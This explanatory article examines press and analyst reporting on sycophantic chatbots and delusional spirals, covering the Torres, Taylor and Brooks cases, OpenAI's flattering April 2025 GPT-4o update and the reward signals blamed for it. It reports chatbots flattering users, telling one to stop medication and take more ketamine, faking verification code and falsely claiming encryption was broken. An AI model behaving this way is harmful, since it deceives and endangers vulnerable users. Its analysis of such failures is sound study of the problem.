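# Journalists and independent analysts on sycophantic chatbots and delusional spirals

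## What did journalists report in 2025 about chatbots and delusions?

In the spring of 2025, American newspapers and magazines began to report on people who developed false, often grandiose beliefs during long conversations with AI chatbots. In an early case, a teacher told Rolling Stone anonymously that her partner had first used OpenAI's ChatGPT to organise his daily schedule. Within four or five weeks, she said, he listened to the chatbot over her and cried as he read its messages aloud. The messages called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker", according to the extract in FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025).

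In such cases the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and praise the user beyond what is true or good for the user. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build on each other's false claims until the user believes them. The press calls the outcome "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The psychiatrist John Torous and his co-authors argue that the label lumps together several distinct phenomena, and Torous says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the cases seen in emergency departments and clinics look very different from those the press describes. Joseph Pierre, who has treated a handful of cases, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, suggests "AI-associated delusions".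 Researchers have seen people slide into delusional thinking while using chatbots, but so far they have no evidence linking chatbots to other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised thought.

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word from the conversation so far. Everything the user and the chatbot have already written affects the next prediction, so a false premise that nobody has challenged tends to persist and become more detailed. Training can reinforce this. After the model has learned to predict text, people rate or compare its answers, and the company uses these scores, called the reward signal, to adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, even slightly and without noticing it, the model learns to agree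 more often. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) propose that sycophancy causes harm in combination with mirroring the user's language and tailoring content to the person. They present this as a research framework that has yet to be tested.

### The reporting from May 2025 to June 2026

The Rolling Stone article, by Miles Klee, appeared on 4 May 2025, days after OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o for flattering users. Klee started from a Reddit thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", which the teacher had opened. The replies, as Mind Matters quotes him, were full of similar stories about relatives who believed they had a sacred mission or had drawn a conscious being out of the software. The teacher had read her partner's chat logs, but most people in the thread were describing someone else's state of mind from the outside.

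Kashmir Hill's article in the New York Times of 13 June had more evidence, because one of the users spoke for himself. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is an illusion controlled by an outside intelligence. ChatGPT wrote that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake those systems from within (eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* repeats the passage). Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could leave it by unplugging his mind. When he told the chatbot which drugs he took, it instructed him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic), and minimise contact with other people. He did all of this, according to the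 excerpt in Longreads. He also asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building, and ChatGPT answered that he could if he "truly, wholly believed" it.

Torres did not jump. He demanded the truth, and ChatGPT replied that he had been "supposed to break", which gave Raw Story its title, *'You were supposed to break'*. His delusion lifted after he asked more questions like this, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hill could quote the chatbot's messages word for word, but she relied on Torres and his mother for the statement that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality.

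Hill also interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who said that a person slowly going insane looks to a corporation like "an additional monthly user". This is a fair point about incentives, since a count of active users includes delusional and contented customers alike, but it isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted delusional customers.

The same article described Alex Taylor, 35, of Port St. Lucie, Florida, who already had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. His father, Kent Taylor, gave his own account in WPTV's *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns*. Alex had been using AI to write a dystopian novel and had grown attached to a chatbot persona he called Juliet. In mid-April, by his father's account, Juliet wrote "They are killing me, it hurts" and called for revenge. According to Futurism's *Death Spiral*, which summarises the Times report,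 Alex became convinced that OpenAI had killed Juliet, and he threatened its executives. Futurism's *Suicide By Bot* draws on a later Rolling Stone article based on transcripts of his chats. It says he was off his medication by then and was trying to make ChatGPT generate pictures of Juliet, and that ChatGPT returned portraits of a murdered woman.

On 25 April Taylor's father told him that the AI was only an echo chamber for his own thoughts, and Taylor punched him in the face. The father called the police twice. While Taylor waited outside the house, he wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to speak to Juliet. The website Suggest reports that this time the reply listed crisis counselling services. Taylor then charged at the officers with a butcher knife, and they shot him dead.

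The evidence here is better than in most of the stories. There are notebooks holding hundreds of messages, and the police chief said on record that the shooting was justified. But when WPTV reported, the police had not released the emergency calls, and the father was still waiting for the return of his son's laptop. The accounts also differ on which chatbot was involved. On WPTV, the father recalls having said "Claude AI", the name of a chatbot from Anthropic, whereas the Times identified the program behind Juliet as ChatGPT.

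Journalists reported more cases over the summer. The technology site Futurism reported on users who had ended up homeless or in involuntary psychiatric care. In July it covered Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, after he posted that he had used ChatGPT to uncover a hidden agency that had harmed more than 7,000 people. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) described the posts and his peers' alarmed reactions. Lewis did not respond to a request for comment, so it was unclear what was wrong with him, if anything.

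Three Wall Street Journal reporters covered the subject, and their prize entry, Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, describes their work. In July, Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, a young autistic man who came to believe through ChatGPT that he had made a major scientific breakthrough and was hospitalized with psychosis. In early August, Sam Schechner and Sam Kessler analyzed ChatGPT logs that search engines had indexed and found the chatbot encouraging beliefs about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries. The logs let them examine conversations without relying on families' memories, but a log rarely shows who the user was, how they were before, or whether they believed what they read. Jargon and Kessler then reported on Stein-Erik Soelberg of Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself after posting long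 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Bobby. A later story covered Jonathan Gavalas, who fell in love with a persona of Google's chatbot Gemini and took his own life.

In August, Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman published their analysis of the chatbot transcript of Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter. Former users were speaking at length about what had happened to them by June 2026, when CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* told the story of Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles. In April 2025, Small had gone to a beach for a sunset date with a fellow writer named Aven, who never came.

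### The reporting as evidence

These reports don't show how common such cases are. Cases came to reporters because they had gone badly, and one story often led to the next. A resident of Greenwich tipped off Jargon about Soelberg, and her coverage of Soelberg brought the tip about Gavalas. Some users contacted journalists because the chatbot told them to, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media* describes. The coverage leaves out people who had a strange conversation and simply stopped, as well as the many users who had no trouble. Only the companies can see all the conversations, and OpenAI later published an estimate of how many users were affected.

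*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) is the most systematic count of press cases. Hudon searched Google News for chatbots together with words such as psychosis, delusion and suicide, screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. All 71 were published between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, so the count misses reporting from spring and summer 2025. The articles largely covered a wave of lawsuits over suicides. Of the 61 with a codable outcome, 35 reported a death by suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. These figures count articles, so a death that ten outlets covered is counted ten times, and they provide little evidence about delusions in particular.

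Hudon's figures are more useful for showing what evidence reporters relied on. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, family testimony in 8, and police or medical documents in one. A prior history of mental illness was unknown or unmentioned in 38 of the 71. Only four articles explicitly raised any explanation other than the chatbot. The wording was more cautious, with 33 articles using "alleged" for the causal link and only five using "caused". But the sample included many lawsuits, so reporters may have chosen "alleged" more for legal reasons than because they doubted the link.

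John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had made the objection about causes the day Hill's article came out. Hill had opened by writing that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. Gruber (2025) accepted that the chatbot had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. Torres had brought up the simulation himself, and to Gruber, a man with prescriptions for sleeping pills, anti-anxiety drugs and ketamine did not sound in stable health.

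The first half of this is right. Hill's evidence shows what the chatbot wrote after the idea came up, and no transcript can show what Torres would have believed without the chatbot. The second half is weaker, because a prescription for insomnia or anxiety is very different from a history of delusions. Lost sleep and drug use are serious rival explanations for a week like his, and Hudon lists both among the facts that such reports tend to omit. But the chatbot had told Torres to stop taking sleeping pills and take more ketamine, so these explanations also depend partly on the conversation. Taylor's illness came first, so the most anyone could claim is that the chatbot made it worse.

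Morrin's review in The Lancet Psychiatry, published in 2026, reaches a similar position from 20 press reports. Its title begins *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, according to Rachel Sim's article for the news site Digit. Morrin concluded that chatbots might validate or amplify delusional and grandiose content, especially in users already vulnerable to psychosis. He left open whether they can produce psychosis in someone without that vulnerability, in a passage that BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* quotes. He and a colleague had already met patients whose delusions a chatbot was confirming, but they did not know how widespread this was until the press stories began in April 2025. No clinical reports existed when he started work. Some researchers complain that the coverage overstates the causal claim. Morrin told reporters he was grateful to the press for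 drawing attention to the problem much faster than science could, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*.

An earlier preprint by Morrin's team, covered in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, examined 17 reported cases. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 15, with Hill's reporting among its sources. The two samples overlap and come from the same pool of news stories, so their counts can't be added together and they don't independently confirm the press reports. In both, use often began with something practical and escalated into fixation, as it did for the teacher's partner, who started with a schedule, and Torres, who started with spreadsheets.

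Evidence from outside journalism is recent and limited. Pierre's patient at UCSF had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors. Clinicians have since described a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who became delusional while using ChatGPT intensively for his studies. A single case like this leaves open whether chatbots can cause delusions in people without known risk factors.

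On 7 October 2026, JAMA Psychiatry published a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center that counted cases in medical records. Its researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022, and classed 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of those cases and had only rarely set off new ones. For 61% it was a first episode of psychosis, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the illness or aggravated one that was already developing. The study covers a single medical centre and uses a rating scale that nobody has validated clinically. It also misses patients whose notes don't mention a chatbot and people whose delusions passed before they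 saw a doctor.

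## Did training on user approval make GPT-4o flatter people?

Two days before the Rolling Stone article appeared, OpenAI named user approval as a likely cause of flattery in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that praised almost anything. In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the version from late March.

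### The April update

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, but offered little detail. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains that OpenAI trains a model on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

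Adding a user-approval signal can make a model more flattering even if the primary signal stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose a blunt answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total and user approval 10%, the blunt answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

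OpenAI's post doesn't say how a click becomes a reward in training. Interconnects, a newsletter on how companies train language models, said user feedback probably entered the training indirectly. Companies commonly do this by training a second model to predict which answers people will approve of and using its predictions as the reward. Any bias in the clicks then affects answers that no user rated.

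Before release, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The company launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the post that the biggest mistake of all was putting the metrics ahead of the testers' judgment.

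Besides the clicks, the system prompt may have contributed to the flattery, since it told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on. Willison found this line by comparing leaked copies of the prompt after Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said the launch prompt had unintended effects. But OpenAI withdrew the whole model a day after it changed the prompt, which suggests that the change wasn't enough to fix the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

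It isn't clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was. Willison was surprised that the company, which had collected them for years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. But in its first explanation, OpenAI described this feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. The April update may have added a new signal based on data that OpenAI was already using in some other form.

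The flattery also began before the April update. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. He later wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. So the added reward signal can explain why the flattery got worse in April, but not why GPT-4o was already flattering people in March.

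The April update's timing limits how much it can explain about the cases in the press. That version was in general use for only a few days. Alex Taylor was already mourning Juliet in mid-April. Eugene Torres asked about simulation theory in May, after the rollback, and Allan Brooks's conversation also began after it.

### Mowshowitz's argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued before the post of 2 May that optimising for user approval leads to absurd flattery. He called OpenAI's first explanation paper-thin and went through the second one point by point.

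Mowshowitz argued that thumbs-up clicks share the raters' bias towards agreement, and that a model rewarded strongly enough for flattery may develop a general drive to please, which is then very hard to train out. He largely agreed with Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023. Shear argued that learning to cheat on user approval is more serious than learning to cheat on a maths test, because the model learns to manipulate people instead of just giving some bad answers. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to use clicks to assess a model but never to reward it.

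This would lose useful information because, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Keeping only the thumbs-down wouldn't solve the problem, since a user who dislikes being corrected can give one to a correct answer.

Mowshowitz made a similar objection to A/B tests. He said that they go wrong wherever the option with the best median outcome is very different from the one with the best mean outcome. The median is the result for the person in the middle of the group, and the mean is the average over everyone, so a few enormous losses can lower the mean a lot without changing the median. He didn't work through an example, but suppose 1,000 people try a more flattering model. 990 of them find it slightly more pleasant and gain 1 unit each, while the other 10 are drawn into a delusional spiral and lose 500 units each. The median outcome is a gain of 1 unit, but the mean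 is a loss of about 4 units.

| | People | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy the flattery | 990 | +1 | +990 |
| Fall into a spiral | 10 | −500 | −5,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | −4.01 on average | −4,010 |

The median user gains 1 unit, and 99% of users prefer the new, flattering version if they judge it by their own gain or loss. Yet the average change is about −4. The average is negative only if each of the ten harmed users loses more than 99 units. If each lost 50, it would be slightly positive. Nobody has measured these quantities for GPT-4o, so the example shows only that a popular update can do net harm.

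A real test might be even less informative, because the people harmed by the new version may not vote against it. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret of the universe is likely to click thumbs-up and come back the next day. Measuring average usage instead of votes wouldn't help, since that person would raise the average. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, but in either case high usage is poor evidence that someone is doing well.

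Small tests also include very few people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed such signs. At that rate, 10,000 testers would include about seven of them. If a new version doubled that number to 14, the increase would look like noise, because splitting 21 people at random between two equal groups produces a gap of 14 to 7 or wider about one time in five. In April 2025, OpenAI would have missed even a large gap because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

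Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI tests for particular faults it already knows about and not for worrying behaviour in general. The company promised a sycophancy test, and he asked what would happen with the next fault that nobody had written a test for. He wanted staff to brainstorm possible failures and to test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might violate. The second proposal is more practical, because the spec is finite and already covered sycophancy, while brainstorming can lengthen the list of known faults but can't complete it. Sycophancy wasn't an obscure risk either, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

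He would rely on expert testers to catch faults that no test covers, and would give them a veto. If they collectively felt something was off, the people who wanted to launch would have to persuade them otherwise. At the very least, he said, OpenAI should find out why the testers were uneasy before overruling them. Testers can be wrong, so a veto would delay some harmless updates, but a delay of a few days does little harm compared with sending a faulty personality to the 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week.

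Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for including real information in its second post and for admitting plainly that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. He also credited its promise to treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. He recognised this as a form of the veto he wanted. It is a weaker form because management still makes the decision. He was stunned that this hadn't been the rule before.

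His main criticism was that OpenAI never said it would stop using clicks as a reward. OpenAI had promised in its first explanation to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but this is still a measure of approval, and a person in a delusional spiral can stay satisfied for weeks. He also thought OpenAI had revealed much more about its decision to launch than about how training had produced the flattery. As an outsider, he had to infer much of the training's effect from the model's behaviour and a few paragraphs by the company, and he was somewhat more confident about the clicks than that evidence justifies.

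### Engagement and retention

Critics also argued that flattery serves OpenAI commercially. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, likened it to the feeds that social media companies tune to hold people's attention. A dark pattern is a design that leads users to act against their own interest. In the Times's August analysis of the Brooks transcript, the Stanford researcher Jared Moore guessed that the chatbot ended messages on cliffhangers because OpenAI optimised ChatGPT for engagement. Andrea Vallone, who worked on safety research at OpenAI, replied that the company optimises for retention, not engagement.

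Engagement usually means how much people use a product, in minutes or messages, while retention means whether they come back. A good tax program might have low engagement and high retention if each user spends an hour a year on it but comes back for decades. Favoring retention over engagement offers little protection against delusional spirals. A user who talks to ChatGPT every day for three weeks about a supposedly world-changing discovery has perfect retention, however long each session lasts.

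The November investigation supports Vallone's description but also shows why it isn't reassuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. By April 2025, they report, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Engineers produced many candidate versions for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. From these, OpenAI released one known internally as HH. In A/B tests, users had preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

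A retention metric favoured the most flattering model that OpenAI is known to have launched. But OpenAI used this metric to choose between finished candidates, and no evidence has emerged that it rewarded the model during training for bringing people back. Choosing between a few candidates shapes a model much less than training, which adjusts it after every batch of scored answers. The effect can still add up over repeated updates, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. Moore's guess about cliffhangers is still unconfirmed. The company's testers complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but the trait could have come from the thumbs-up signal, from human raters who like a helpful offer at the end of an answer, or from fiction in the training text.

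OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but the figure includes deluded users as well as satisfied ones, as does the monthly user count that Yudkowsky mentioned.

### What OpenAI knew and what it wanted

There is little evidence that OpenAI intended the flattery, though it did want warmth. Over the years, its Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had turned a prim chatbot into more of an empathetic friend, and the April update, HH, was supposed to make the personality more intuitive. But the company's own rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew HH within days, which did some damage to its reputation. The lawsuits don't establish intent either. Seven complaints filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o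 too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, as Fortune (2025) reported. Even if true, these allegations would show that OpenAI ignored a danger, not that it meant to create one.

It is also hard to believe that nobody at OpenAI noticed, though the company's account differs from the Times's. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team found HH too quick to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be accurate if staff discussed the problem informally and no one entered it in the formal review, but OpenAI's statement would then have understated what its staff had seen. The Times's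 account depends on employees' recollections, several of them anonymous, and neither OpenAI nor the Times has published the messages.

The evidence best supports the view that good user data led OpenAI to tolerate a fault it only partly understood. In both accounts, testers had misgivings, but the company gave more weight to the favourable data. There is no sign that the people who approved HH expected it to feed delusions. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was describing concerns from 2020, when OpenAI staff argued over an app for artificial companions, so her remark shows that people at the company understood the general risk, but not that anyone connected it with this update.

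The rollback is stronger evidence than the launch that OpenAI tolerated flattery. OpenAI went back to the March version, called GG internally, which Altman had publicly counted among the sycophantic ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and this time OpenAI knew that it flattered users. In its post of 2 May, the company described the restored version as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, soon tested the restored version himself.

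### After GPT-4o

GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had fixed much of the behaviour but still faced the commercial pressure that had favoured HH.

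In *AI Craziness Notes*, on his site thezvi, Mowshowitz compared two tests that use a simulated person to see whether a model encourages delusions. In Spiral-Bench the simulated person resembles an internet crackpot, while in a test by Tim Hua the person has mental problems that could lead to psychosis or real danger. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench, scoring below even GPT-4o, but did quite well on Hua's test. Clicks from ChatGPT users can hardly have caused Claude's poor Spiral-Bench score, so a model can learn to encourage strange ideas in other ways. A good score with one kind of vulnerable user is also weak evidence of how a model will treat another.

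By November 2025 Mowshowitz was arguing that the traits that made GPT-4o unsafe were the ones its admirers loved. He thought a version with only the good traits was possible but extremely hard to make. He believed that only a very small percentage of GPT-4o's users were in serious trouble, and he accepted that some isolated people might otherwise have no company at all, though he doubted that they could judge its long-term effect on themselves. He objected to OpenAI quietly passing sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5. He thought OpenAI should either offer the old model openly, perhaps with a disclaimer, or withdraw it on an announced date.

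OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026. In *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, links the decision to eight lawsuits. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of the company's reasons.

Newer models may also flatter users, but in ways that are harder to spot. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, a 2026 follow-up, Goedecke says he doesn't know whether the leading models are less sycophantic overall. They flatter GPT-4o's devotees less, but he increasingly suspects that they are getting better at flattering "smart, neurotic information workers" like his own readers. If he is right, a test that looks for open praise would miss this flattery.

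## What does Allan Brooks's transcript show?

Goedecke worries about flattery that users may not notice. The flattery in Allan Brooks's transcript is obvious to an outside reader, yet Brooks trusted it for three weeks. In May 2025 Brooks, a 47-year-old Toronto recruiter with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. Hill and Freedman analysed the conversation for the New York Times, and DT Next republished their article under licence as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

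Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT took 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, filling over 3,000 pages. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

Brooks gave the reporters an export of all his ChatGPT conversations, and they analysed those from 6 May onwards. They read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to search the text by theme and summarise it day by day, and wrote code to check their statistics. They also sent parts of the transcript to outside experts and to OpenAI, which the Times is suing over copyright. The method is reliable for word counts and quotations, but less reliable for claims that something never happened in the conversation, because the reporters read only part of it closely and AI summaries can leave things out.

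### How the conversation developed

Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes, a question about his dog and advice during his divorce. On 6 May, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

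Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, saw this as the turning point, when ChatGPT's answers went from fairly plain and accurate to flattering. She attributed the change partly to training on human ratings. Toner once sat on OpenAI's board and tried to oust Altman, so she isn't a neutral observer of the company, but the quoted messages do show the change of tone she describes.

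By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, Brooks was asking ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. He hadn't finished high school, and the chatbot had just called his vague idea about time and mathematics "revolutionary". ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" because they tend to continue a scene as an improvising actor would. Advice to get some sleep doesn't fit a story about groundbreaking mathematics. Toner said that staying in role can override a company's safety rules, and that this becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer.

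Brooks's reality checks were of little use partly because he put them to the chatbot that had made the claims, in the same conversation, so each answer depended on the earlier ones. If the checks had been independent, each with even a 10% chance of a correct answer, the chance of 50 wrong answers in a row would have been only about 0.5%.

Starting a new chat might not have helped, because ChatGPT had gained cross-chat memory in February 2025. This feature is on by default and carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. Toner thought it might be making the problem worse, since a new chat no longer starts from scratch. Hill and Freedman noted that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase at about the time the feature arrived. But OpenAI also released its flattering versions of GPT-4o that spring, so we can't tell from the timing which change was responsible.

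Five days in, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich. By then the theory was called "Chronoarithmics". Its premise was that numbers can "emerge" over time instead of staying fixed, and ChatGPT told him it had uses in logistics, cryptography and quantum physics. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT first wrote real programs to break encryption. When these made little progress, it still told him that the formula had cracked the encryption protecting global payments.

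Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked at the formulas and programs and was not persuaded. He said they mixed the precise meanings of mathematical terms with looser ones. He also said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often take the easiest path and "just cheat". Brooks lacked the expertise to notice, and the long, polished replies looked rigorous. Faked verification is a separate problem from flattery, since a curt chatbot that invented a test result would also have misled him.

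ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people of the disaster that could follow if the formula broke encryption. It drafted his messages and suggested that he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile. Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Only a mathematician at an American federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others were silent because his findings were so serious, so he could take their silence as a sign that he was right. It also told him that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable".

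Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher, wondered whether ChatGPT's cliffhangers served to keep users engaged. He thought chatbots might also have picked up such plots from thrillers, science fiction and film scripts in their training data.

Brooks's best friend, Louis, saw screenshots, thought Brooks might be onto something and came to believe in the project, as did other friends. ChatGPT generated business plans that included jobs for them, and a picture of a force-field vest that Brooks thought he could build for $400.

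By late May no expert had confirmed anything. Brooks asked ChatGPT again whether it might all be a hallucination, and it insisted that the work was sound. He then described the project to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which stopped defending the work after a long exchange. According to Hill and Freedman, it acknowledged his distress only after that, when he wrote that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse".

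### The clinical disagreement

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who runs a laboratory for mental health innovation at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the transcript and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to Brooks's long hours without enough food or sleep and his grandiose ideas about his inventions. Altman had said OpenAI tries to cut such conversations off or suggest another way of thinking, but Vasan saw no sign of this. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

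Vasan and the therapist judged different evidence. Vasan read what Brooks wrote in May, while the therapist met him more than a month after the belief had collapsed, when a manic episode could already have passed. But a man who thinks he must avert a global security disaster may lose sleep over it without being manic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the American psychiatric manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks's belief fits that definition poorly. He explained away weeks of silence from experts, but he kept asking for checks and gave up the belief soon after Gemini contradicted it. Louis believed the story too, which suggests it could persuade someone who wasn't spending 14 hours a day with a chatbot.

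Vasan and Brooks also disagreed about cannabis. Brooks used it regularly, and used more as the conversation made him anxious. Vasan thought this was significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. His history is evidence against cannabis as the sole cause, but weaker evidence against a higher dose combined with little sleep. The increase can't explain how the episode began, because it was a response to stress from the conversation.

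### The replay test

Hill and Freedman also tested whether other chatbots would have gone along with Brooks. They gave excerpts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through the companies' developer APIs. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, and the model had to write the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt began. In one excerpt, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted the chatbot, was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Both models affirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

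Yet Gemini had rejected the same story when Brooks described it in a new chat. Hill and Freedman attribute the difference to context: the new chat presented the whole fantastic scenario at once, while the excerpts came from a story built up piece by piece. This is plausible, but Brooks was also asking Gemini for an assessment, whereas in the published excerpt he was declaring his faith. A chatbot that tends to go along with the user might respond differently to these two messages even without any earlier conversation.

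The test gives little reason to think that length itself is the problem. Fewer than 20 messages, out of more than 5,000 exchanges, were enough to get agreement. It may matter more that the earlier replies had already accepted the premise. The test also can't show that Claude or Gemini would have led Brooks from pi to levitation beams, since both were continuing ChatGPT's replies as if those replies were their own. The reporters don't say how many excerpts they tried.

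Results from an API may not match what ordinary users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between ChatGPT's chat interface and its API. It also reports that the same model's safety behaviour reversed in a second test two months later.

### Chat logs from 19 users

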